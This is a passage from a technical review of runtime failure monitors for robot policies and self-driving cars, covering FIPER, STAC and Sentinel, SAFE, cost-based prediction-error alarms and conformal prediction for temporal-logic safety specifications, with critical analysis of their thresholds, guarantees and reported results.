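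With the T-shaped object, however, the same score detected only 17 per cent of failures. Agia and colleagues found that a different novelty score, based on distances between embeddings, performed strongly on this task. They explain that unusual states happened to be correlated with failure there. How well novelty predicts failure therefore depends on both the score and the task, and a developer needs some failed rollouts to tell which score will suit a new task.

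### FIPER: novelty combined with uncertainty about actions

FIPER, Römer and colleagues' method, raises an alarm only if two scores are high at the same time. The first is a novelty score from random network distillation, in which one network has fixed random weights and a second learns to reproduce its outputs on embeddings from successful rollouts. The score is the distance between the two networks' outputs, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar embeddings.

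The second score measures how scattered the policy's plans are. At each planning step, the monitor samples between 30 and 256 plans from the policy. For each future step in the plans, it sorts the predicted gripper positions into small cells and computes the entropy

−Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of plans in each cell. It then adds up the entropies over all steps of the plan.

Entropy suits these policies better than variance does, because variance can be larger when a policy has two clear options than when it has no clear plan. Suppose the plans are grouped into cells one centimetre wide according to where they pass an obstacle. If half pass 10 centimetres to the left and half pass 10 centimetres to the right, the variance is 100 square centimetres, but the plans fall into only two cells, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the plans are instead spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, the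 variance is only about 5 square centimetres, but the entropy is 3 bits.

FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent planning steps and compares each sum with its own threshold. The window helps because a policy can often recover from a brief anomaly. When monitors used only the current step, they flagged most of the successful rollouts.

The pretzel task shows why the second signal can help. In some rollouts, the researchers twisted the rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent. The twist wasn't visible in the first camera image and became apparent only after the robot had put one end of the rope down and the rope moved back towards its original position. The entropy score caught all ten failures in this task, while random network distillation caught 77 per cent on average over five training runs. However, only two of the ten failures came from twisting, so this is weak evidence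 about hidden changes.

### How much of FIPER's advantage comes from its threshold

FIPER's figures in the table look much better than those of FAIL-Detect's score, at 92 per cent of failures caught against 55, but the two used different kinds of threshold. Römer and colleagues chose, for each method, the window and threshold type that worked best across the test tasks. For FIPER this was a simpler time-varying threshold, set separately at each step, to which the conformal guarantee does not apply. For FAIL-Detect's score it was the constant conformal threshold. The researchers also reported FIPER's results with the conformal thresholds:

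| Monitor and threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect's score, constant conformal | 55% | 16% | 0.35 |
| FIPER, constant conformal | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| FIPER, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| FIPER, simpler time-varying | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

With a constant conformal threshold, FIPER was only slightly more accurate than the novelty score, and it raised alarms later. With the conformal band, it caught 17 percentage points more failures at the same false-alarm rate, but it again raised alarms later. Adding action entropy seems to help, but much of the main reported difference comes from a more sensitive threshold.

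Even the conformal versions raised more false alarms than intended, with rates of 13 and 16 per cent against an average target of 5.5 per cent. Römer and colleagues attribute this to the altered scenes, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They also used the same rollouts to train the novelty score and set its threshold, although the guarantee strictly requires separate rollouts.

Requiring both scores to be high, rather than either one, made a large difference. With the simpler threshold, an alarm on either score caught every failure but flagged 95 per cent of successes. If a missed failure could injure someone, an operator might still prefer an alarm on either score with the more cautious constant threshold. That combination caught 93 per cent of failures with a false-alarm rate of 57 per cent.

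### Sentinel: plans that contradict each other

Agia and colleagues look for a different sign of trouble, a policy that keeps changing its mind. Successive plans overlap. If a policy plans 16 steps and the robot carries out 4, the old plan and the next one both cover the same 12 future steps. Their method, called STAC, samples a batch of plans at each planning step and compares the two batches over the overlap. One of its distance measures is

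D = E[κ(a, a′)] + E[κ(b, b′)] − 2E[κ(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are plans from the old batch, b and b′ are plans from the new one, and κ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical plans and approaches 0 for very different ones. If every old plan goes left around an obstacle and every new one goes right, D is close to 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. If both batches are split evenly between left and right, D is about 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so planning both routes does not in itself raise D.

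STAC adds up D from the start of the rollout and raises an alarm when the total passes the 95th percentile of totals from successful rollouts. In Close Box it caught 99 per cent of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent overall and 7 per cent for boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The novelty scores flagged every successful rollout with those boxes. This comparison is the strongest evidence here that a signal from the policy's behaviour can separate harmless novelty from failure. On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes.

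A sensible decision can look like an inconsistency. If the old plans are split evenly between left and right and the new plans all go left, D is about 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, even though the policy has only chosen a direction. Römer and colleagues found that STAC struggled for this reason on tasks with many valid ways to proceed.

The other reason is that a running total grows with time, and failed rollouts usually last longer. Suppose the distance were exactly 1 at every step, successful rollouts took at most 50 steps and failed ones ran to a limit of 75. A threshold of 60 would then catch every failure without a false alarm, even though the total only counted steps. Römer and colleagues found that running totals could increase accuracy but made detection much slower, and that they worked much better on tasks where failed rollouts lasted far longer than successful ones.

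Rollout length may explain part of a large disagreement between the two papers. On the task with the T-shaped object, Agia and colleagues report that STAC caught 95 per cent of failures with under 5 per cent false alarms. Römer and colleagues applied it to rollouts released by Agia and colleagues for the same task, but summed the distances over a window of recent steps instead of the whole rollout. Their version caught 49 per cent of failures with 7 per cent false alarms. The window and the choice of threshold also differed, and may account for some of the gap.

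### A vision-language model that judges progress

A policy can also fail while its plans stay consistent. In a simulated task, Cover Object, two robot arms had to cover an object with a cloth, but the policy tended to let go of the cloth before reaching the object. STAC caught only 12 per cent of these failures.

Agia and colleagues therefore combined STAC with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, in a system called Sentinel. The vision-language model gets a video of the rollout so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It writes questions about what happened, answers them, assesses progress and then outputs "ok" or "failure". Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or the vision-language model does.

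| Task | Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, mostly erratic failures | STAC | 99% | 6% |
| | Vision-language model | 77% | 9% |
| | Sentinel | 100% | 13% |
| Cover Object | STAC | 12% | 7% |
| | Vision-language model | 85% | 7% |
| | Sentinel | 88% | 11% |
| Chair, real robot | STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| | Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| | Sentinel | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

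Combining the two monitors helps most when they catch different failures. In Close Box, the combination caught one more failure in a hundred than STAC alone but doubled the false-alarm rate.

The vision-language monitor's performance depended heavily on which model the researchers used. GPT-4o did well in Close Box but flagged 95 per cent of the successful rollouts in Cover Object as failures, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet there, with a majority vote over three prompts. Claude flagged 65 per cent of the successes in Close Box. Sentinel sets its threshold without failed rollouts, but choosing between such models requires labelled examples of successes and failures. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably judge the videos better.

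A vision-language model could also filter novelty alarms, so that the monitor raises an alarm only when the scene is unusual and the model judges that the robot is failing. The Close Box figures give a rough estimate of the effect. The novelty scores flagged every rollout with an unfamiliar box, so on those rollouts the filtered monitor would perform the same as GPT-4o alone, catching 69 per cent of failures with 5 per cent false alarms. The filter would remove nearly all the false alarms, but it would also delay the early novelty warnings, because GPT-4o's verdicts of failure came an average of 21 seconds into a task with a limit of 24. The researchers queried the model only twice per rollout, and its average response took 14 seconds, so a faster model might reduce the delay.

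### SAFE: a classifier that learns from failures

FAIL-Detect, FIPER and STAC are all built without data from failed rollouts, because failures can be dangerous to produce and are too varied to list. *SAFE* (2025) instead trains a classifier on both successful and failed rollouts. It is meant for vision-language-action models, large policies that follow written instructions and can attempt many tasks. Unfamiliar tasks are part of normal use for these policies, so novelty is a poor sign of failure.

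The classifier's input is the activity of the policy's final layer. In one version, a small network g turns each feature vector e into a number, a sigmoid function σ squeezes this to between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total:

s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Training raises the score in failed rollouts and lowers it in successful ones. It needs only one label per rollout, for whether the robot accomplished the task, and doesn't need the time of the failure. The other version uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Both versions compare the score with a conformal band from successful rollouts and take less than a millisecond per step. By comparison, sampling ten plans instead of one slowed two of the policies by factors of 1.5 and 2.2.

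The researchers trained the classifier on some tasks and tested it on others. The simulated tests used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, and SimplerEnv, with four tasks on each of two robots. The real-robot test had 13 tasks with 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts each, for 780 rollouts in total. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed rollouts from successful ones on unseen simulated tasks.

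| Policy and tasks | SAFE, running total | Nearest neighbours | FAIL-Detect's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 73.5% | 69.5% | 52.9% |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 80.4% | 84.6% | 83.1% |
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 73.3% | 70.3% | 73.2% |
| π₀ (reproduction), SimplerEnv | 84.8% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Average | 78.0% | 73.9% | 71.0% |

SAFE performed best on average but not in every test. On tasks that had appeared in training, its better version averaged 82.3 per cent against 81.3 for nearest neighbours, so its learned classifier had a clear advantage only on new tasks. On the real robot, the running-total version did best, and the recurrent version scored close to a nearest-neighbour method.

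The comparison does not show how well pure novelty detection performs, because the researchers also gave the distance-based methods data from failed rollouts. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to features from successful rollouts minus the distance to features from failed ones. They trained FAIL-Detect's model twice, once on each kind of rollout, and subtracted one score from the other. Subtracting scores in this way resembles the earlier remedy of dividing the training density by a second density for the expected anomalies. The approach seems to work reasonably well when examples of both outcomes are available, and such examples may account for much of SAFE's advantage over true novelty monitors.

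SAFE's threshold is less well supported than its ranking. SAFE computes its conformal band from successful rollouts on tasks seen in training, but unseen tasks follow a different distribution, so the stated false-alarm rate is not guaranteed on the unseen tasks it is designed for. Its running total also raises the same concern as STAC's, to the extent that failed rollouts last longer than successful ones.

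### Does the alarm come before the failure?

Most of these tests measure when the alarm came but not when the robot made its mistake. A detection time of 0.30 means that FIPER raised its alarm, on average, 30 per cent of the way to the time limit. That is a long warning if failure means running out of time, but it is too late to prevent a failure in which the robot dropped a block 20 per cent of the way to the limit.

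The SAFE paper marks by hand the moments when a person would say that a failure had happened or that someone should intervene. It reports that SAFE could detect failures early, potentially before those moments. In the two failed real-robot rollouts it illustrates, however, one alarm came after the policy had frozen and the other after the object had slipped from the gripper. Agia describes Sentinel as a method that detects failures as they occur and is not designed to predict them. Römer and colleagues similarly conclude that conformal thresholds are better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them, because the thresholds require stronger evidence.

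An alarm after the mistake can still help, for example by stopping a robot from repeatedly pushing a jammed chair, but it can't save a dropped glass.

### Task failure is not the same as a safety violation

All four lines of work define failure as not completing the task. Agia and colleagues state explicitly that a policy fails if it does not earn enough reward within the time limit. Under this definition, a robot fails if it stops safely with one lid open and succeeds if it closes the box but breaks a lid.

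The researchers noticed the second case when they collected calibration data. They removed by hand the rollouts in which the policy succeeded unacceptably, because a monitor calibrated on rollouts with damaged lids would treat such damage as normal. But they labelled the test rollouts by reward alone, so an alarm raised as the robot broke a lid would count as false if the robot then closed the box.

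Task failure and danger can occur separately, as they did in the earlier robot-arm experiment by Haider and colleagues. The benchmarks in this section don't report how often this happened, so their miss rates don't measure how often a monitor misses danger. Suppose that 40 of 100 rollouts fail at the task and 10 involve damage, 4 of them in rollouts that succeed. A monitor that flags all 40 task failures and none of the 60 successes would have a perfect score but miss 4 of the 10 cases of damage.

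## Forecasting the trajectory and its cost

To warn of danger, a monitor needs a way to compute it from future states. One measure is the cost function already in a self-driving car's planner, which gives higher numbers to worse situations. Another is the robustness value, the margin by which a trajectory meets a safety specification. Monitors built on these measures forecast how the scene will develop and use the cost or margin to measure the danger. The forecasts come from learned models that can also be wrong, and much of a monitor's design therefore goes into allowing for their errors.

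### Prediction errors that raise the planner's cost

A self-driving car usually has a prediction module, which forecasts where other road users will go, and a planner, which chooses the car's own path. People are hard to predict, so the forecasts are often wrong, but only some of the errors are harmful. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of another car that the module expects to stay in its lane. The forecast is equally wrong whether that car turns into the self-driving car's lane or away from it, but only the first error is dangerous, because the second leaves the road clearer than expected.

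Their planner's cost adds up seven terms. It rises when a collision is near in time, when other road users are close, when the car is far from its goal or its reference path, and when it drives at the wrong speed, moves harshly or reverses. The monitor reuses this cost in four steps:

1. For each other road user, sample M possible future paths from the prediction module.
2. Compute the planner's cost for each sampled path at each future time step, and sort the M costs for that step from lowest to highest.
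3. When that time step arrives, compute the cost again from where everyone actually is.
4. Raise an alarm if the observed cost is at least as high as the sampled cost in place M − n.

With n = 0, the observed cost must equal or exceed every sampled cost. With n = 6, it only has to reach the seventh highest. The planner needs the sampled paths and their costs anyway, so the extra check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

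The monitor raises an alarm only after another road user has started to do something unexpected. It can still do so before a collision, because the cost rises as the time to collision shortens. But if the module correctly predicts a dangerous manoeuvre, the observed cost is no higher than expected, so the monitor raises no alarm. Farid and colleagues leave that case to the planner, which has the correct forecast.

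### What the binomial bounds mean

Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as an observed cost in the top share p of the costs that the prediction module considers possible. The monitor has only M samples of those costs, so it can misjudge where the top share begins. Each sample has probability p of landing in the top share. A false alarm can happen only if at most n of the M samples land there, and a miss only if more than n do. Both probabilities come from the binomial distribution:

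P(false alarm) ≤ Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ (M choose i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᴹ⁻ⁱ

P(miss) ≤ Σᵢ₌ₙ₊₁ᴹ (M choose i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᴹ⁻ⁱ

Together, the two sums cover every possible number of samples in the top share, so they always add up to 1, and no choice of M and n makes both small. With p = 0.05, n = 0 and M = 59, the false-alarm bound is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85 per cent, and the miss bound is 95.15 per cent. Setting n to 6 raises the false-alarm bound to about 97.3 per cent and lowers the miss bound to about 2.7 per cent.

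Farid and colleagues say that this is a limit of their analysis and not of the monitor, and the monitor's alarm probabilities support them. The bounds describe the worst case, in which the observed cost is right at the edge of the top share. If a share q of the possible costs is higher than the observed one, then with n = 0 and M = 59 the monitor raises an alarm with probability (1 − q)⁵⁹. This is about 55 per cent when q is 1 per cent and 94 per cent when q is 0.1 per cent. If the observed cost is higher than any the module can predict, the alarm is certain.

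Both bounds treat the observed cost as fixed and only the monitor's M samples as random. They therefore don't give the probability that an alarm is true, although Farid and colleagues interpret them that way after stating their theorem. Suppose 6 per cent of the possible costs are higher than the observed one, which puts it just outside the top 5 per cent. The monitor then raises an alarm in 0.94⁵⁹, or 2.6 per cent, of draws. This is within the 4.85 per cent bound, but all of those alarms are false. The share of alarms that are true also depends on how often anomalies occur, which the formulas don't include.

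### Results on recorded driving

Farid and colleagues tested the monitor on 260 scenarios from nuPlan, a driving data set in which other road users can react to the car. The scenarios contained 2,568 prediction horizons, each the period that one forecast covers. The researchers labelled each horizon by looking at plots of the predicted and actual paths, without using costs or likelihoods. They marked about 90 horizons (3.5 per cent) as containing a harmful prediction error.

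They compared the monitor with five others. Two "degradation tests" also compare observed costs with predicted ones, but use different statistics. A time-to-collision monitor assumes everyone keeps their current speed and direction. A reachability monitor raises an alarm if the worst behaviour by other road users could cause a collision. A likelihood monitor raises an alarm when another road user goes somewhere to which the prediction module gave a low probability density.

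| Monitor | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rank (Farid and colleagues) | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Partial degradation test | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Uniform degradation test | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Reachability | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The false-alarm and miss rates are for each monitor's best threshold, which the researchers chose using the labels. The three cost-based monitors performed similarly, so using cost as the signal seems to matter more than the exact rule. Even the time-to-collision monitor, which ignores the learned forecasts, did much better than likelihood. But harmful errors were so rare that most alarms from any of these monitors would still be false.

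An engineer without labelled data would have to set the threshold from the binomial bounds. The researchers tried this with p = 0.05. A version designed to keep false alarms below 5 per cent raised them in 3.4 per cent of harmless cases, but missed 28.8 per cent of harmful ones. Another version, designed to keep misses below 5 per cent, missed 13.9 per cent. Misses exceeded 5 per cent because the theorem limits only how often the monitor misses a cost in the top 5 per cent, and the people who labelled the data used a broader definition of harm. The best threshold in the table corresponds to roughly the top 35 per cent of predicted costs.

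Some misses happened because the forecasts were wrong but widely spread. If a module's forecasts cover almost every outcome, including near-collisions, few observed costs will be higher than the sampled ones. The monitor is therefore least sensitive when the prediction module is most uncertain.

The researchers also ran the monitors on 3,890 collision-free horizons of human driving. The likelihood monitor flagged 58.5 per cent of them, the time-to-collision monitor 17.4 per cent, the reachability monitor 8.8 per cent and the cost-based monitors between 5.4 and 6.4 per cent. Some of the cost-based alarms were reasonable. In one, a pedestrian whom the module expected to stand still moved quickly towards the car at a crossing. The likelihood monitor's rate depends partly on the threshold the researchers picked, a density of 0.05, so the difference in AUROC is better evidence.

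The likelihood in these tests measures how unlikely another road user's movement was according to the prediction module, whereas most novelty monitors measure how unusual the raw input is. The tests show that unlikely behaviour on the road is often harmless, but they don't directly evaluate an input-novelty monitor.

### Writing a safety specification in temporal logic

A planner's cost combines safety with comfort and progress, so a high cost may only mean a slow or bumpy ride. Lin and colleagues, whose cartpole experiment compared likelihood with safety, avoid this by forecasting the robustness value of a written specification. They use signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what a system must do and when. Its simplest statements compare a quantity with a limit. For example, "the aircraft is less than 10 metres from the centreline" has the robustness value 10 − |p|. Operators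 then combine such statements:

| Operator | Meaning | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| not A | A is false | The value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | Both are true | The smaller of the two values |
| always A | A is true at every step in a time window | The smallest value in the window |
| eventually A | A is true at some step in the window | The largest value in the window |
| A until B | B becomes true in the window, and A is true up to then | For each step, take the smaller of B's value and A's lowest value so far, then choose the largest result |

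Suppose a forecast puts the taxiing aircraft 4, 2 and 1 metres from the centreline over the next three steps. The requirement "always within 10 metres" has margins of 6, 8 and 9, and its value is the smallest of these, 6. The requirement "eventually within 1.5 metres" has margins of −2.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and its value is the largest, 0.5. Joining the two requirements with "and" gives the smaller of their values, 0.5.

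With "until", an engineer can require a car to drive slowly until it is far enough from an obstacle. Lin and colleagues used a simpler specification in their tests, requiring the car to stay more than a set distance from every obstacle for the next five steps.

At each step, the monitor takes the last five states of the car, forecasts the next five and computes the robustness value of the forecast. It then subtracts a margin C for forecasting errors and raises an alarm if the result is negative. Suppose the car must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls, and the forecast distances are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 metres. The robustness value is 0.2. The monitor raises no alarm with a margin of 0.15, but it does with a margin of 0.25, even though the forecast contains no violation.

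### Standard conformal prediction

The simplest way to choose C is to look at past forecasting errors. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, run the forecaster on K calibration trajectories and record, for each,

error = forecast robustness value − actual robustness value

The error is positive when the forecast was too optimistic. If the engineer will tolerate a share d of errors above the margin C, then C is the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − d)⌉-th smallest error. As with the earlier conformal thresholds for novelty scores, the ranking guarantees that the actual value is at least the forecast minus C with probability at least 1 − d.

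Unlike calibration on successful rollouts, this calibration gives some protection against missed violations. The monitor misses a violation only when the forecast is above C but the actual value is zero or less, which means the error is greater than C. Missed violations are therefore at most a fraction d of all cases.

But this guarantee does not by itself limit the miss rate, which is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor misses. Suppose that d is 0.05 and that 10 of 1,000 trajectories are unsafe. The guarantee allows about 50 errors above the margin, so the monitor could miss all ten unsafe trajectories and the guarantee would still hold. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10 per cent when 1 per cent of trajectories are unsafe, d would have to be 0.001, which requires at least 999 calibration trajectories.

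Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in a simulator of the F-16 fighter aircraft. The specification required the aircraft to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration flights and set d to 0.05. The lower bound held in 96 of 100 test flights, and no flight that the monitor passed violated the specification. They also tested two learned lane-keeping controllers in the CARLA driving simulator, with 200 calibration runs for each. The bound held in 95 of 100 runs for each controller. The monitor passed one run of the imitation-learning controller that later left the permitted part of the lane.

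The paper also describes an indirect version that computes an error margin for each future state and then finds the worst robustness value within those margins. This version can show which part of a specification is at risk, but it divides d among the forecast steps. For 200 steps and d = 0.05, each step gets 0.00025, and a finite margin needs at least 3,999 calibration trajectories. The researchers did not try it on the cars because they had too little calibration data.

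Both versions assume that the calibration and test trajectories come from the same distribution. The guarantee also holds only for a single check at a time chosen in advance. A monitor that checks at every step has many chances to be wrong, so the probability of at least one error in a run can be much higher than d.

### Allowing for a limited change in conditions

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) allows the distribution to change by at most ε. One way to measure the change is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

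The method uses a higher percentile of the calibration errors to make up for the change. With total variation distance, the level is

(1 + 1/K)(1 − d + ε)

In one of the researchers' examples, d is 0.2, ε is 0.142 and K is 2,000. The standard method would use the 80th percentile, while the robust method uses the 94th. When they tested both methods on altered aircraft trajectories, only the robust method reached the intended 80 per cent coverage.

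The level cannot exceed 1, so ε must be smaller than d. The method also needs more data as ε approaches d. With d = 0.1, it needs at least 49 calibration trajectories if ε is 0.08 and 99 if ε is 0.09. If ε is 0.1 or more, no amount of data gives a finite margin.

Fairly small physical changes can use up this allowance. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that carries a box past a human inspector and must move slowly near them. The box originally started at a random point in a 20-centimetre square, which they then shifted by 1 centimetre along both axes. The two squares overlap by about 90 per cent, so the total variation distance between the distributions of starting positions is about 0.10. A 3-centimetre shift along both axes would raise it to 0.28, above the 0.2 they used for d. The method requires a bound only on the change in forecasting errors, which can be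 smaller. The researchers estimated that change at between 0.05 and 0.08.

The estimate of ε came from 800 trajectories in the altered setting, which engineers would not have before deployment. They would have to guess ε instead, and the guarantee would be only as reliable as that guess.

### A margin that adapts during operation

Lin and colleagues use adaptive conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about how conditions change. The monitor keeps a working level d(t) and sets the margin at the corresponding percentile of the errors it has observed so far. After each forecast, it checks whether the actual error was within the margin and updates the level:

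d(t+1) = d(t) + g(d − miss)

Here d is the target share of misses and g is the step size. The value of miss is 1 when the forecast's error was greater than the margin and 0 otherwise. A miss differs from a missed alarm because it counts whether or not there was danger.

With d = 0.1 and g = 0.005, a miss changes the level by 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.0045, and a hit changes it by 0.005 × 0.1 = +0.0005. A lower level means a larger margin. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level is steady when one forecast in ten is a miss. If the forecaster suddenly becomes unreliable and misses 23 times in a row, the level falls from 0.1 to below zero. The guarantee then requires an infinite margin, which triggers an alarm whatever the forecast is.

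The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If m is the share of misses over T steps, then

m − d = (d(1) − d(T+1)) / (gT)

The level can't go far below 0, where the margin is infinite and no forecast can miss, or far above 1, where every forecast misses. This puts a fixed limit on the numerator, so the difference between m and d shrinks as T grows. With the values above and a starting level of 0.1, m is at most 0.1 + 21/T, which allows up to 41 misses over 200 steps, compared with 20 at the target rate.

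The three methods make different assumptions and offer different guarantees:

| Method | Assumption about operating conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (Lindemann and colleagues) | Same distribution as the calibration data | At one chosen time, the error is within the margin with probability at least 1 − d |
| Robust (Zhao and colleagues) | Distribution differs by at most a known ε, smaller than d | The same, with a larger margin |
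| Adaptive (Lin and colleagues) | None about the distribution, but the monitor must learn the actual robustness value after each forecast | Over a long period, the average share of misses approaches d |

### Retraining the forecaster

A large margin can compensate for bad forecasts, but it also causes false alarms. Lin and colleagues therefore add incremental learning, which uses forecasting errors to improve later forecasts. When the error in the robustness value passes a threshold, the monitor saves the ten states involved. The researchers later group the saved trajectories by similarity and train an additional forecaster on each group. During operation, the monitor uses the forecaster whose training group best matches the car's recent movement.

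The old forecaster is worth keeping after retraining. In one example, the original model forecast poorly at corners. Retraining improved the forecasts there but made them worse on the straights, so the monitor switches between the two models. Similarity to training data helps the monitor choose a model but does not trigger the alarm.

### Tests on two simulated cars

Lin and colleagues used a simulated model car that drives around a square of hallways 1.5 metres wide. A network trained by reinforcement learning steers the car using 21 distance readings from a laser scanner (LIDAR). The specification required the car to stay more than 0.3 metres from the walls. They created unfamiliar conditions by removing three or five of the LIDAR rays or adding noise to the readings.

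In the other study, a simulated race car on a two-lane track had to stay more than 5.4 metres from other vehicles. Training included one other vehicle, and the unfamiliar conditions included up to two, three, four or five.

The table gives average results over ten trials for several of these conditions. Recall is the share of violations for which the monitor raised an alarm, or 1 minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct. Warning time is the number of steps between the alarm and the violation, up to five.

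| Condition | Monitor | Recall | Precision | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, ordinary | No margin | 0.40 | 0.93 | 2.75 |
| | Standard | 0.66 | 0.68 | 3.30 |
| | Adaptive | 0.90 | 0.56 | 4.50 |
| Hallway, five rays missing | No margin | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.91 |
| | Standard | 0.56 | 0.85 | 3.13 |
| | Adaptive | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.11 |
| | Adaptive, retrained | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.75 |
| Hallway, heaviest noise | No margin | 0.79 | 0.97 | 4.02 |
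| | Standard | 0.90 | 0.79 | 4.49 |
| | Adaptive | 0.96 | 0.61 | 4.80 |
| | Adaptive, retrained | 0.98 | 0.79 | 4.89 |
| Race track, up to five vehicles | No margin | 0.82 | 0.71 | 4.16 |
| | Standard | 0.90 | 0.67 | 4.52 |
| | Adaptive | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.88 |
| | Adaptive, retrained | 0.98 | 0.59 | 4.93 |

The results with heavy noise and with extra vehicles fit the researchers' reasoning. The adaptive margin caught more violations but also raised more false alarms, and retraining then removed some of them.

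With five rays missing, recall was 0.56 with both the standard and the adaptive margin. Retraining raised recall to 0.94 but lowered precision from 0.92 to 0.76. It also reduced the average position error from 0.103 to 0.081, still well above the 0.052 in ordinary conditions. Lin and colleagues explain that retraining improved the forecasts less than under the heaviest noise because fewer errors were large enough for the monitor to save, about 30 per cent compared with 44 per cent. When retraining for this condition, they also gave crashes four times as much weight as other trajectories, which may have made the forecasts more pessimistic.

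The studies also tested the robust method, but its results are hard to interpret. In ordinary hallway runs, forecast errors fell within its margin only 41 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the standard method. With the same calibration data, the robust margin should never be smaller than the standard one. Lin and colleagues blame the size of the change in conditions, but this cannot explain why the robust method did worse than the standard one.

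Their objection that such changes are too large for the method is more convincing. They estimated total variation distances between 0.14 and 0.45, all above their limit of d = 0.1. Even ordinary runs exceeded this limit, although estimation error may explain part of the excess, since only about ten of the 67 ordinary race-car runs (15 per cent) were used for calibration.

### Limits of the adaptive guarantee

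Lin and colleagues derive a safety theorem from the bound on misses. If the monitor raises no alarm during the period, the average probability of meeting the specification is at least 1 − d − 21/T, for the values of d and g above. The theorem does not apply to a period once an alarm has occurred, and it does not limit the miss rate or the false-alarm rate.

The theorem guarantees only an average over time, so a car can crash even in a run without an alarm. Hallway runs lasted at most 200 steps. If a car hits a wall at the end of a 200-step run, the five-step specification fails only in the last few steps and holds for about 97 per cent of the run. The theorem guarantees only about 79 per cent for a run of that length, approaching 90 per cent as runs get longer. The guarantee would therefore hold even if every run without an alarm ended in a crash.

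The margin also adapts late, because the monitor can compute the actual robustness value of a five-step forecast only after those five steps. If the car's behaviour changes suddenly and it crashes within five steps, the margin cannot adjust to the change before the crash. As printed, the algorithm also compares each delayed error with the current margin instead of the margin it used for that forecast. The average it controls is therefore not exactly the error rate of its alarm decisions, although the two should be close when the margin changes slowly.

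The monitor in these studies also has better information than the controller. Lin and colleagues assume that it has an exact map and the exact positions of the car and all obstacles. When they removed LIDAR rays, they did so only for the controller. The tests therefore measure how well the monitor forecasts the car's movement, not how well it locates the car. On a real car, a broken LIDAR might also give the monitor wrong data, unless the monitor has its own sensors.

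Retraining has a similar limitation because it needs trajectories from the altered conditions, and the monitors retrained for missing rays learned partly from crashes. Crashes are harmless in a simulator, but a real car that lost five LIDAR rays for the first time would have only the original monitor, with a recall of 0.56. The retrained monitor, with a recall of 0.94, would become available only after the car had collected enough errors.

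The studies compare forecasting monitors only with one another, not with input-novelty monitors. They show that forecasting can give several steps of warning in unfamiliar conditions, but they don't show how much better it is than a novelty score on the same runs.

### Successors from 2026

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates robustness values directly from images, without needing exact states. A single calibration covers a family of specifications because the monitor estimates values for a few building blocks, such as "the car has kept its distance for the last ten steps", and combines them with "and" and "or". "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger, so if the estimate for every building block is within C of its true value, the estimate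 for every combination is too.

The researchers compared two designs on a simulated pedestrian crossing. One estimates only the current distances and speeds from each image and keeps a running record, and its bounds were tighter over short periods. The other estimates each building block directly, and its bounds were up to four times as tight over long periods. Both met their stated coverage on real driving data from Waymo.

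However, the monitor by Hoxha and colleagues lacks the forecasting and adaptation of the monitor by Lin and colleagues. Its specifications refer only to the past, so it certifies that the car has been safe but does not forecast whether the car will stay safe. Its guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and the paper leaves adaptive methods for future work.

*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns temporal-logic rules from trajectories and does not raise alarms. It handles changed conditions by weighting each calibration trajectory by the ratio of its density in the new setting to its density in the old one, so trajectories that are more common in the new setting than in the old one count more. Estimating these ratios requires a limited amount of data from the new setting.

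*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) uses the forecast to change the controller's action. In a simulation of an F-16's engine, a learned controller sets the throttle to hold a target airspeed. A safety filter forecasts the airspeed for different throttle settings, subtracts a conformal margin and looks for a setting that still meets the specification. If none does, it chooses the setting with the best worst-case value.

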